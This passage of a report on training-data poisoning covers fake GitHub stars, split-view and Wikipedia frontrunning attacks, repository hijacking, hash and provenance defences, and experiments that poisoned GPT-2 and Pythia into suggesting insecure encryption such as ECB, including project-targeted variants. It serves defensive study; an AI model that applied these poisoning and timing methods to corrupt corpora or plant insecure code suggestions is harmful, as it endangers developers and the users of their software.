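| Repositories flagged for lockstep | 82.03% | 90.70% |
| All flagged repositories | 70.05% | 90.42% |
| Random repositories | 5.03% | 5.03% |
| All flagged accounts | 18.77% | 57.07% |
| Random accounts | 3.54% | 3.54% |

The difference between 90.42% and 5.03% is strong evidence that StarScout finds something real. The table also shows that the low-activity pattern is weak without postprocessing. But GitHub deletes malware whether or not its stars are fake, and owners sometimes delete their own repositories, so a deletion is only indirect evidence of fake stars. Deletions are even less helpful for judging the 1,783 flagged repositories that were still online, which a developer building a corpus would most need to classify correctly.

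Some of the repositories StarScout flagged could belong to honest owners. If a teacher asked 60 students to star ten course projects in the same month, their accounts would match the lockstep pattern, and projects with few other stars would also meet the postprocessing rule. He and colleagues point out that even if StarScout were about 99% precise, it would have wrongly flagged about 180 repositories. They say its evidence isn't enough to justify punishing anyone. They didn't test how much the results depend on the cutoff of 50, because rerunning the analysis on so much data was impractical.

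### What this means for training corpora

He and colleagues didn't check whether any flagged repository entered a training corpus, and most of the repositories would have been poorly suited to data poisoning. The deleted repositories often had names referring to pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and the researchers infer that most were traps for people looking for those things. Of all the flagged repositories, 83.90% were active for less than ten days. A code model would also learn little from a repository like those Terefos describes, which contain a description and a download link.

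Flagged repositories that are still online are more likely to enter a corpus than deleted ones. Hao He and colleagues read a random sample of 299 such repositories, excluding any that had appeared on GitHub's Trending page or were linked from published packages. About 31% were spam or phishing. If the same was true of all 1,783 repositories in this group, roughly 1,200 were ordinary-looking projects. Many were about AI, including code for academic papers and startups' products. These projects could stay online long enough for a crawler to find them, and their bought stars could help them pass a popularity filter. Nothing in the study suggests that their owners had poisoned the code.

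Bought stars don't seem to attract many real users. In He and colleagues' statistical model, a 1% increase in fake stars was associated with a 0.07% increase in real stars the following month, compared with 0.36% for a 1% increase in real stars. After two months, the association with fake stars became slightly negative. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove cause and effect. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) used a stronger method, buying stars for randomly chosen repositories with new Python packages. They describe the result in their title as a "(non)-impact" on downloads.

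Fake stars can help an attacker reach a model even if they convince no one, because they can still get a repository past a popularity filter. A programmer who sees 600 stars can also notice that nobody has reported a bug or proposed a change, but a filter with a minimum of 500 stars admits the repository anyway.

More complex measures of popularity may be harder to manipulate. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared on GitHub's Trending page, which lists projects that are attracting attention. The researchers' archive covers only five programming languages, so the true number is probably higher, but they think that GitHub's ranking removes most repositories whose popularity is superficial. InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* reported that nine new accounts posted fake versions of popular AI tools within two hours in November 2026. The site says that such repositories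 are reaching GitHub's popular lists with bought stars. It is a small site describing a single batch, so its report can't show how often this happens.

### Faked forks, downloads and likes

Developers can't solve the problem by counting another signal, such as forks, because forks can be faked too. About 7.5% of the accounts in the campaigns that He and colleagues studied divided most of their activity between starring and forking, and the researchers think these accounts belonged to merchants who sell both. Help Net Security's *GitHub-hosted malware campaign uses split payload to evade detection* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which throwaway accounts starred and forked malicious repositories. One repository claimed to offer a version of the AI assistant OpenClaw and listed a contributor who had a 568-star project of his own and may have helped in good faith. If a filter also counts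 forks, as the one in *Seed-Coder* does, buyers need to purchase slightly more but can still use the same kind of seller.

Download counts are also easy to inflate. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals abused GitHub, YouTube and VirusTotal to push crypto-stealing malware* (2026) describes a campaign whose tools had more than 44,000 downloads on SourceForge, another software-hosting site. About 37,460 of the downloads, or 85%, seemed to come from Android devices, although the tools ran only on Windows and macOS. Someone may have set up a large number of phones to download the files. Check Point Research's *From stars to upvotes fake reputation fueling a crypto clipboard hijacker* says that fake accounts had probably inflated the campaign's stars, forks and ratings as well.

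Popularity counts are also inflated on Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets. In May 2026, a repository that imitated an OpenAI release reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two formats, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. This is good evidence that the likes were inflated, but the evidence for the downloads is weaker because HiddenLayer doesn't show where they came from.

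In the largest recent case, the security company JFrog found 1,559 malicious repositories on 1,557 GitHub accounts, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026). The accounts were only about two weeks old and had given each other around 340,000 stars, or about 200 per repository. That total is about 9% of the number StarScout linked to campaigns in five and a half years. Because the accounts that owned the repositories supplied the stars, the operators did not need a merchant.

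### What GitHub does about it

GitHub removes both fake stars and malicious repositories, but not always together. He and colleagues found malicious repositories that had lost all their stars but were still online, and suspect that GitHub doesn't routinely connect the two. In their examples, one repository had lost almost all of its 149 fake stars, while another still had 175 of 197 after a year. The second had looked like a machine-learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware.

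GitHub also acts on outside reports. He et al. reported 130 phishing repositories, all of which had disappeared by August 2025. The blog post *What does GitHub's security team even do?* says that GitHub deleted all 10,000 malware repositories on a list the post's author had published, but took no further action. The author argues that GitHub should have used the list to search for similar repositories, since their descriptions were almost identical.

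Criminals can plan for these deletions. JFrog found that after GitHub removed an earlier group of about 500 repositories, the operators created more than 1,500 new ones in 11 hours. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the researchers think the attackers expect their pages to last only a couple of days and prepare the next batch in the meantime. Hugging Face disabled the campaign's pages, while GitHub was still investigating.

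He et al. suggest that GitHub stop weighting all stars equally. It could give more weight to stars from active users or from developers who use the project in their own software, and ignore stars from suspicious accounts without telling their owners. GitHub is better placed to do this than outsiders because it can see private information such as IP addresses.

### How a dataset builder could use a detector

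StarScout's code and results are public, so developers who train on older corpora can check their data for the 18,617 flagged repositories without waiting for GitHub to act. The same check on an open corpus would show how many of them it contains, which He and colleagues didn't measure.

For a new corpus, the developer could run the detector before applying the popularity filter, then either exclude every repository with a suspected campaign or subtract the suspected fake stars and filter on what remains. With subtraction, the invented repository with 40 real and 600 bought stars would fail a 50-star minimum but pass a 10-star one. Subtraction is fairer to popular projects that fake accounts starred as camouflage, because a project with 10,000 real stars and 300 fake ones would still have 10,000.

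False alarms would also do less harm in dataset building than on GitHub. If StarScout wrongly flags an honest project, GitHub could damage the owner's reputation by acting on the result, whereas a dataset builder would lose one repository out of many thousands. The builder could therefore use a cutoff below 50. The low-activity pattern would then produce more false alarms, since a small project might easily have ten stars from people who tried GitHub once.

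The developer would need good data on who starred what, and when. StarScout relies on GH Archive. If that log now held only 2% of stars, the same share as it held of issues in August 2026, a purchase of 600 stars would appear as about 12, too few to trigger any of StarScout's rules. The developer could ask GitHub for each repository's list of stars, but GitHub limits the rate of such requests. The developer would also need lists from repositories outside the corpus, because a seller's other customers may not have qualified for it.

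A detector is also little help when an attacker needs only a few stars. The Stack v3 uses stars to choose between near-duplicates, so an attacker who copied a file from a project with three stars and changed one line would need only four stars to have his version kept. He could get them from four accounts of his own.

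## Content that changes after selection, and how to fix it in place

A developer who filters repositories by star count may not download them until months later, and whoever controls the address can replace the content in between. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that depend on this kind of timing. The paper covers images and Wikipedia articles, but the first attack also applies to code with few changes.

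Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker can already put files into the training data. Carlini and colleagues asked how an attacker could do that without guessing which parts of the web a developer will collect. Guessing is often unnecessary because dataset maintainers publish their lists of URLs and Wikipedia publishes its snapshot schedule.

### Split-view poisoning

Large image datasets usually contain web addresses instead of images. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 408 million addresses with a caption for each, and developers download the images themselves. Distributing the images would require the maintainers to have a lot of storage and could cause copyright and privacy problems. In split-view poisoning, the maintainer sees one image at an address and the developer later downloads a different one.

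The simplest way to take over an address is to buy its domain name. Owners rent these names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name. Suppose a maintainer lists a photo of an apple in March, the website's owner lets the domain lapse in October, and an attacker buys it in December. From then on, everyone who downloads the dataset gets the attacker's image with the caption "apple". The condition on the times is

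$$t_{\text{listed}} < t_{\text{changed}} \le t_{\text{downloaded}},$$

and the attacker must still control the address at $t_{\text{downloaded}}$. He doesn't need to know when that will be. Developers who downloaded the dataset before December are safe.

Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They kept the expired domains that a registrar had for sale and ranked them by images per dollar. According to the paper's text, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. The paper's table, which gives 2023 figures, has a slightly lower range for the same datasets, from at least 0.01% to at least 0.61%. The last column below multiplies those percentages by the size of each dataset.

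| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,000 |
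| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 600 |

Even $60 a year would have been enough to do damage, since it would have let an attacker control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. Older datasets generally have a larger share of expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. The maintainers of COYO-700M spent nearly a year collecting it, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

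The attacker can't change the captions, so the researchers tested whether replacing images alone would work. For each of ten objects, such as an apple, they found 1,000 images that were captioned with the object's name and hosted on domains for sale. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced all 1,000 with a single unrelated picture, then trained a model to match images with captions. The model identified the unrelated picture as the chosen object in 60% of cases. A second test tried to make a filter for sexual images flag harmless pictures, and succeeded about 90% of the time. Each target needed only 0.00025% of the dataset, roughly a fortieth of the share that $60 would buy. The success rates are rough because each test had ten targets and the researchers trained only one model, but they show that controlling images alone can be enough to poison a model.

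Carlini and colleagues also checked whether people still download these old lists. They bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning errors instead of images. To avoid counting ordinary web crawlers, they counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and made at least half of its requests for that dataset. They found more than 800 downloads in six months, and an attacker could have poisoned all of them.

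The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In CC3M, one domain had both a new owner and changed images, but the owner was a domain reseller who served advertisements. The evidence that LAION-400M was not attacked is weaker, because about 183 million of its images had changed by August 2022 and the researchers could examine only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved.

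### Frontrunning poisoning

The second attack needs control for only a few minutes. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors reverse about half of malicious edits within five minutes. Developers, however, train on snapshots, complete copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes regularly, because it forbids them to crawl the live site. If an attacker edits an article just before the snapshot software copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if someone reverses it on the site ten minutes later. If $\Delta$ is the time an edit lasts before someone reverses it, the condition is

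$$t_{\text{copied}}-\Delta \;\le\; t_{\text{edited}} \;\le\; t_{\text{copied}}.$$

If editors need 20 minutes to undo the attacker's edit and the software copies the article at 3:00 pm, the attacker must make it between 2:40 and 3:00.

He can predict the copying time fairly well. Snapshots of the English Wikipedia begin on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs each copy a block of articles in order of their ID numbers, and the whole process takes nearly a day. Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, publishes the starting time, and the speed changes little from one snapshot to the next. The attacker can therefore estimate when the software will reach article $i$:

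$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}}),$$

where $t_0$ is the start of the new snapshot and the other two times are from the previous one. If the software reached an article nine hours into the last snapshot, it will probably reach it about nine hours into the next. Wikipedia doesn't publish $t_{i,\text{prev}}$, but its edit history narrows it down, because the software must have copied the article after the last edit that appears in the snapshot and before the first edit that doesn't. Neighbouring articles narrow the range further.

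Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the copying time, on average. About 32% of reversals take longer than an hour. To calculate how many edits would get into a snapshot, they used

$$A(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\bigl(1-p_{\text{rev}}(\hat t_i+a;\,t_i^{\text{high}})\bigr)\cdot \mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat t_i+a\le t_i^{\text{low}}\bigr].$$

Here $D$ is the set of articles, $\hat t_i$ is the predicted copying time, and $a$ is an adjustment that lets the attacker edit a little earlier. The true copying time lies between $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$. The first factor is the chance that the edit survives until the latest possible copying time. The last factor is 1 if the edit comes before the earliest possible copying time and 0 otherwise. With the best choice of $a$, the result is 6.5% of articles.

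This estimate is cautious, because an edit that the formula counts as a failure could still have been in place when the software copied the article. An attacker could also try again after each reversal. But Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried to edit millions of articles, so 6.5% is better read as the chance that a single edit succeeds. The researchers made no edits, and inferred the reversal times from 18 months of editors' comments. For other languages, their estimates range from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

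Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. It still seemed to be there two years later, when *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency published with the FBI and other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, described the snapshots as happening at known times.

Frontrunning matters less for code, because no editor reverses changes to a stranger's repository. An attacker who owns the repository can leave the poisoned files in place until a crawler arrives. Timing the change to a crawl would be useful mainly to someone who had broken into a popular project and expected its owner to notice within hours. It would also be harder than on Wikipedia, because The Stack's crawls don't follow a twice-monthly schedule. The list behind The Stack v2 dates from September 2023, while *The Stack v3* has a cutoff of August 7, 2025, according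 to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*.

### Repository names that change hands

A list of GitHub repositories has the same weakness as a list of image addresses. An address such as github.com/example/parser identifies an owner and a project, but not a particular set of files, and the owner can change the files at any time. An attacker could therefore publish a harmless project, wait until it appears on a public list of training repositories and then poison it, without buying a domain or taking over anyone's account.

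An outsider can also take over a repository address that used to belong to someone else, an attack security researchers call repository hijacking. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026), a study of the tools that iPhone programmers use to install shared code, explains that when an owner changes their username, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one. The redirect lasts until somebody else registers the old username and creates a repository with the same project name. The old address then leads to the newcomer's files.

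The same study points out that taking over a redirected GitHub address gives less warning than buying an expired domain. A website goes offline when its domain expires, so someone may notice before an attacker takes over, whereas a redirected GitHub address keeps working until the attacker replaces it. Registering a GitHub username is also free.

GitHub has some protection against this. Its *Personal account reference* states that a deleted account's username becomes available to anyone after 90 days. However, GitHub permanently retires the combination of owner and project name if the repository had more than 100 clones (full downloaded copies) or more than 100 uses in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks, in the week before the deletion. It also retires the combination if the repository contained an action listed on GitHub's Marketplace. The same thresholds apply when an owner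 changes their username, according to GitHub's *Username reference*. GitHub doesn't release usernames for inactivity, so an account that merely looks abandoned is safe.

The rule dates from April 2018. Two months earlier, the owner of go-bindata, a popular tool for Go programmers, had deleted his account, according to Donat Studios' blog *Space Cat, Prince Among Thieves*. The blog described the rule as a "decent half step" and called for GitHub to retire every name from a deleted account or provide permanent links to individual repositories.

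The rule probably protects few of the repositories in a large training corpus. It depends on weekly clones, and a project can collect hundreds of stars over several years without ever reaching 100 clones in a week. Aqua Security's *GitHub Dataset Research Reveals Millions Potentially Vulnerable to RepoJacking* points out that a repository's old name gets no protection if the repository became popular only after its owner moved it to a new one. The article also mentions that researchers have repeatedly found ways around the rule.

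The security software company Aqua Security randomly sampled 1.25 million repository names from GitHub's public activity in June 2019. It found that GitHub redirected 36,983 of them (about 3%) to a new address and that their old usernames were free. A similar list of 100,000 repositories of the same age would have about 3,000 such addresses. But the company didn't check whether GitHub had retired the names, so the share that an attacker could have taken is lower. Its researchers also tried the attack with harmless code, which ran on a few computers connected to large companies. They also found a Google project whose instructions still used the old GitHub name of Socratic, a company Google had bought. Anyone could have registered that name.

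Public directories have the same problem. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined directories of MCP servers, programs that connect AI models to outside tools. One directory still linked to a developer's old username after he had submitted the same server under a new one. The researchers counted a username as available when GitHub returned a "not found" error. This could overcount available usernames, because the error may not show whether the 90-day wait has ended.

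These studies are about programs that people download and run, not training data, but an old address that leads to new files would affect a crawler in the same way. An attacker's replacement repository could also inherit the original's stars if a developer adds them up by repository name from a historical log. The developer can avoid this by using GitHub's numeric repository ID, which doesn't pass to another repository with the same name.

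### Which code corpora fix their contents

A dataset can avoid these problems by identifying files by their content instead of their location. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single character gives a different hash. Git, the system that GitHub uses to track changes, computes a hash for every commit from the files it contains and the hash of the commit before it. A commit hash therefore identifies the exact version of every file in the project at that point, and the history before it.

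| What the dataset records | What can change before download |
|---|---|
| Repository name | the files, and who owns the address |
| Numeric repository ID | the files |
| Commit hash | nothing, though the commit may become unavailable |
| Content hash of each file | nothing, though the file may become unavailable |
| The files themselves | nothing, unless the maintainer publishes a new release |

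If the developer checks either kind of hash, an attacker who replaces the content can at worst cause a missing file. Git's traditional hash function, SHA-1, is no longer ideal because researchers have made pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A newer function such as SHA-256 is safer.

Developers fetch The Stack v2's files from Software Heritage using content hashes as identifiers. In *How to download the dataset in bulk?*, Chinglin asked for a quicker method than fetching files one at a time, and another user shared a script but had the same question. The inconvenience has a security benefit, because once a file is archived, nothing its owner later does on GitHub can alter the archived copy.

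Software Heritage builds its identifiers the same way as Git. *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* (2024) gives the example of a commit from the image-processing program Darktable, whose identifier is a short prefix and a 40-character hash. The archive can also reconstruct repositories that have disappeared from their original site, which solves much of the availability problem in the table.

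*The Stack v3* gets its files from a direct crawl of GitHub rather than from Software Heritage, and its developers published the files themselves. The full version takes up more than 110 terabytes. It stores each distinct file once and links it to the repositories that contain it, according to Hugging Face's *stack-v3-full*. A smaller version for training puts each repository's code in one row with the repository's name, numeric ID and commit hash, according to Hugging Face's data card. A developer can therefore look up the exact commit a suspicious file came from.

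Neither corpus is open to repository hijacking once its maintainers have collected the files. An attacker has to get malicious files in before the crawl, as with any other poisoned repository. The risk is greater for a research group that publishes only repository names, or for a developer who downloads the projects on an old list again to get newer code. Freezing a corpus also preserves any poison already in it, and removing the poison later doesn't help anyone who keeps using an older release.

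### Where hashes fall short

After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six of the ten image datasets (CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B) began publishing SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests they had recorded. A developer who checks downloads against the published hashes is fully protected against split-view poisoning, but the tool's check is optional.

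Many developers have a good reason to leave hash checking off. Websites often resize or recompress their images, and even a harmless change produces a new hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals from 2018. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the images still available. According to the researchers, this is why LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional.

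Some developers don't check hashes even when they have them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, included hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. In PubFig's case, users had to run the check separately.

Reviewers of the paper by Carlini and colleagues objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it doesn't reveal a new kind of weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, including three released without hashes after they first published their findings. The reviewers are right that the fix was well known, but that doesn't make a dataset without it any harder to poison, and it doesn't affect the measurements of expired domains and downloads.

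Developers who use hashes to verify training data should lose much less of it when the data is code than when it is images. When a website replaces an image, the old version is usually gone, whereas Git keeps earlier versions of a file. A developer with a commit hash can fetch the original version even if the project has changed since, unless the owner has deleted the project or rewritten its history.

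Processing a file can also stop it from matching its original identifier, as happened to every file in which BigCode masked sensitive details. To check the corpus at every stage, a developer needs one hash for each file as downloaded and another for the file as processed.

A looser comparison would tolerate harmless changes, but it would also let in harmful ones. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes an image, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to have the same perceptual hash as the original. With code, the attacker wouldn't need to design around the check. The poisoned file in the earlier example had one extra line and was 98% similar to the original, so any check loose enough to allow ordinary edits would accept it.

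A matching hash also doesn't mean the file was safe when the maintainer first collected it. If an attacker publishes a poisoned file before the crawl, the dataset will preserve it, and every later hash check will pass. Finding such a file requires inspecting its content, for example with filters.

Even a careful look may not be enough, because a PDF can show one text on the page and give another to the software that extracts text for a language model. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) studies such PDFs, and its reviewers note that many PDF readers and language-model services are vulnerable. The file never changes, so its hash stays valid, and a person who opens it sees only the harmless version.

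### Random order and delay

Wikipedia can't use hashes to stop frontrunning, because the malicious edit is part of the page when the snapshot software copies it. Carlini and colleagues suggest making the attacker keep his edit in place for longer. One way is to copy the articles in random order, so that he can't tell when the software will reach a particular one. If editors take an average time $\Delta$ to reverse an edit and the snapshot takes time $T$, a single edit at a random moment fails with probability of about

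$$1-\frac{\Delta}{T}.$$

With $\Delta$ at 2.5 hours and $T$ at 24 hours, this is nearly 90%. The remaining 10% isn't comparable to the 6.5% that the researchers estimate for the existing fixed order, because their estimate uses deliberately cautious assumptions, so comparing them doesn't show how much random order would help. Random order would help less if the attacker had many accounts and repeated the edit each time someone reversed it.

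Delaying the snapshot looks more promising. Wikipedia could copy an article, wait a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors reverse about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. The corrections have to come from trusted editors, because otherwise an attacker could use the delay to remove good content. Malicious edits could still survive if few people read the article or if the edits look correct to a human reader.

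Random order would do little for code, since the owner can leave a poisoned file online for years. Waiting a few months could be more useful if the developer then dropped every repository that had disappeared. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* found that most repositories with fake stars don't stay online for long, so this would remove many of them. It would also remove projects that GitHub had identified as malware. But nobody would have a reason to report an ordinary-looking project that suggests a weak encryption mode, so it would probably still be online after the delay.

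### Provenance and signatures

A hash identifies a file but doesn't record its provenance, meaning where it came from, when someone collected it and what they did to it afterwards. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) describes how the Software Heritage archive records provenance for public code by linking each file to the places where its crawlers found it and the times of their visits. By February 2023, the archive held more than 14 billion distinct source files from over 210 million places. Because it stores identical files only once, a developer who learns that one repository was poisoned can find exact copies of its files in other projects.

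Provenance records can contain false information. Git lets programmers enter any name and email address as the author of a commit, and GitHub uses the email address to decide whose profile to show. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) warns that an attacker can use this to make code appear under a respected programmer's name. Someone who selected files by their authors' reputation would then collect the attacker's code.

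A digital signature prevents this kind of impersonation. The author signs the commit with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Like a hash check, a signature check can fail for harmless reasons. According to GitHub, commits signed with a GitHub-provided email address lose their "Verified" label if the programmer changes their username. An attacker can also sign poisoned files with their own key, so a valid signature shows who made a commit but not whether the code is safe.

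Dataset maintainers can also sign their lists of hashes. Otherwise, someone who broke into a maintainer's account could replace both the files and the hashes, and every check would still succeed. Carlini and colleagues also propose publishing the lists in a public log, like the one that records websites' security certificates. The log would reveal whether a maintainer had sent different lists to different developers.

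### What official guidance asks for

The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners adopts most of these defences. It recommends that maintainers of lists like LAION's attach a hash to every item, download the items again periodically, and remove or review any that have changed. It also recommends that developers check the hashes as they download and discard any items that don't match. For sites such as Wikipedia, it recommends a random snapshot order or a freeze long enough for editors to review recent changes.

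The guidance also recommends that developers store data they have already collected in a signed, append-only database, where each processed version is a new entry and whoever makes a revision signs it. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the data. Developers who use somebody else's dataset or model should consider requiring a formal certificate that it contains no data known to be compromised. For public code, such a certificate would have limited value because it would not cover poisoned files that nobody has found yet.

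The NSA's recommendations aren't legally binding and are mainly for organisations that use AI systems, such as government agencies and defence companies. They don't discuss how much data would be lost by discarding every changed item, which for CC3M would be most of the images still online.

The NSA's guidance is less useful to developers who crawl the open web, which is closer to how they collect public code. A crawler has no trusted original to compare its files with and no editors to catch malicious changes. The guidance suggests accepting an item only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them. That would work poorly on GitHub, where an attacker can copy a file into any number of repositories for free, and where most legitimate projects contain code that appears nowhere else. The NSA advises organisations that can't afford to check web-crawled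 data properly not to use it until some system for establishing trust exists.

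## What poisoned files teach a code model

A poisoned file that passes every earlier check enters training like any other file. Its effect on the model depends largely on how many clean examples of the same situation the corpus contains. Security choices are rare in ordinary code, so an attacker's files can outnumber the clean examples of one such choice while making up a tiny part of the corpus.

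### Why a few files can change an answer

Suppose token $k$ follows a certain context $n_k$ times in the corpus, and the model gives it probability $p_k$. Training the model to predict the next token means minimising the loss for that context,

$$L=-\sum_k n_k\log p_k,$$

which is lowest when each probability equals the token's share of the examples:

$$p_k=\frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

In a hypothetical corpus, 300 calls set a mode for AES encryption, of which 270 use CBC and 30 use the insecure ECB. A perfectly trained model would give ECB a probability of 10%. If an attacker adds 800 files with one ECB call each, ECB accounts for 830 of 1,100 calls, and its probability rises to 75%. The attacker would need only 241 files to make ECB the top suggestion, with 271 calls against 270 for CBC.

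The attacker competes only with clean examples of the same coding choice, which may be few. For example, in the training corpus that Schuster and colleagues used, 2% of the repositories contained code that selects an AES mode.

Because the choice is rare, accuracy tests are also unlikely to reveal the attack. If a fraction $f$ of a test's predictions involve the trigger, changing all of them can lower accuracy by at most $f$. For example, if 100 predictions in a million are encryption modes, accuracy can fall by at most 0.01 percentage points.

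Real models use the same weights for similar pieces of code instead of keeping a separate count for each context, so they can apply what they learned from poisoned files to programs they have never seen. Schuster's team encouraged this by inserting the poisoned line at random places in unrelated files, so the line was the main thing the files had in common.

### The attack on GPT-2 and Pythia

The founding experiment used two code-completion models, GPT-2 and Pythia. GPT-2 is a general language model with over 100 million parameters. Pythia, from Microsoft's Visual Studio editor, processes code as a tree of grammatical parts and completes only attributes, such as the name of an encryption mode within an encryption module. The researchers trained their own versions of both on Python files from 2,800 popular GitHub repositories and set aside 300 more for testing.

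The first of the three baits was ECB. The second was SSLv3, an obsolete version of the protocol that protects web connections. It is easily confused with SSLv23, a safe and common option that excludes SSLv3 despite its name. The third concerned password-based encryption, which turns a password into a key by repeating a calculation many times, so that guessing passwords takes longer. The bait was a number of repetitions much lower than the 1,000 the paper gives as the minimum.

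Each attack used at least 800 files containing the bait. For ECB and SSLv3, the researchers added another 800 files that used the same software module in ordinary ways, so that the model wouldn't suggest the bait every time the module appeared. They put the files for all the baits into the corpus together and trained a new model of each kind. They trained GPT-2 for only one pass over the corpus.

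To test the models, Schuster and colleagues inserted unfinished security choices into 1,500 other files and recorded what each model suggested.

| Model | Bait | Top suggestion before | Top suggestion after | Average probability before | Average probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ECB | 0.0% | 100.0% | 7.8% | 88.2% |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | 2.2% | 90.5% | 21.4% | 60.9% |
| GPT-2 | too few repetitions | 0.6% | 77.4% | 8.0% | 24.5% |
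| Pythia | ECB | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | 0.0% | 39.5% | 0.0% | 36.9% |

The third row shows that an attacker's suggestion can rank first without a high probability. GPT-2 gave the low number an average probability of only 24.5%, but that was usually enough because the model spread the rest over many other numbers. Moving ECB to first place was easier because it was already among GPT-2's top five suggestions in every test file, and the attack only had to change their order.

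The ECB attack on Pythia failed to make ECB the top suggestion, although it raised the share of cases with ECB in the top five from 72.8% to 91.8%. The researchers don't explain the failure. When they fine-tuned a finished Pythia model directly on the untargeted poisoned files, ECB still came first in only 0.1% of cases, so the cause is probably something about Pythia rather than dilution by clean code.

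Poisoning did not make either model less accurate overall. The clean GPT-2 model had the right completion among its top five suggestions 92.7% of the time, and the poisoned versions scored between 92.6% and 92.9%. Pythia scored 88.5% before poisoning and between 88.5% and 88.8% after. But in a narrower test, where the researchers asked for other attributes of the two attacked modules, the share of correct top suggestions fell from 60% to 50% for encryption and from 41% to 29% for SSL. A developer would already have to suspect those modules to run such a test.

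These percentages come from a simulated editor that filtered out invalid options before ranking the rest. The results for untargeted data poisoning come from a single training run per model. Neither limitation could explain a difference as large as the one between 0% and 100%, but the smaller differences are less certain.

### Attacks on one project or company

An untargeted attack affects everyone who writes the relevant kind of code, while a targeted attack affects only files with a feature that identifies the victim, such as a company's copyright notice, a programmer's name or a module that one project imports everywhere.

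One of the paper's examples is a program for downloading music from the NetEase streaming service. Every file in the project begins with a comment that includes the project's name. The attacker makes one set of files in which that comment comes shortly before an encryption call that uses ECB, an insecure mode, and another set without the comment in which the call uses a secure mode. A model trained on both sets learns to suggest ECB when the comment is present and a secure mode otherwise.

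In the NetEase project, GPT-2 gave CBC a probability of 92.9% and ECB 3.8% before the attack. Afterwards it gave ECB 100.0%. In other projects, its average probability for ECB fell from 5.6% to 0.0%. Someone who tested the poisoned model only on other projects would therefore find it slightly safer than the original.

That demonstration used model poisoning. Data poisoning was less precise, even though Schuster and colleagues increased the poisoning set for GPT-2 to 3,000 files with the bait and 3,000 with the secure choice. Before the attacks, every figure in this table was at most 3.7%.

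| Model | Bait | Top suggestion in targeted files | Top suggestion in other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ECB | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-2 | too few repetitions | 37.7% | 25.4% |
| Pythia | ECB | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | 96.7% | 11.7% |

With model poisoning, the three GPT-2 attacks reached 70–74% in the targeted files and stayed below 1% elsewhere. With data poisoning, the attack on password-based encryption affected other files almost as much as the targeted ones, with GPT-2 assigning the bait an average probability of 36.8% and 39.8% respectively. This spillover harms more people, but it probably also makes the attack more likely to be discovered. Each row is based on only three targeted repositories, so the exact percentages could easily have been different with other targets.

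A feature that identifies a project is easy to find if the project's code is public. In a test on more than 200 repositories, three or fewer features covered over half of the files in about 60% of the repositories, and those features almost always appeared in less than 1% of files from elsewhere. Private code would be harder to target, unless the company that owns it puts the same copyright notice on its public projects.

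### Tests on current models

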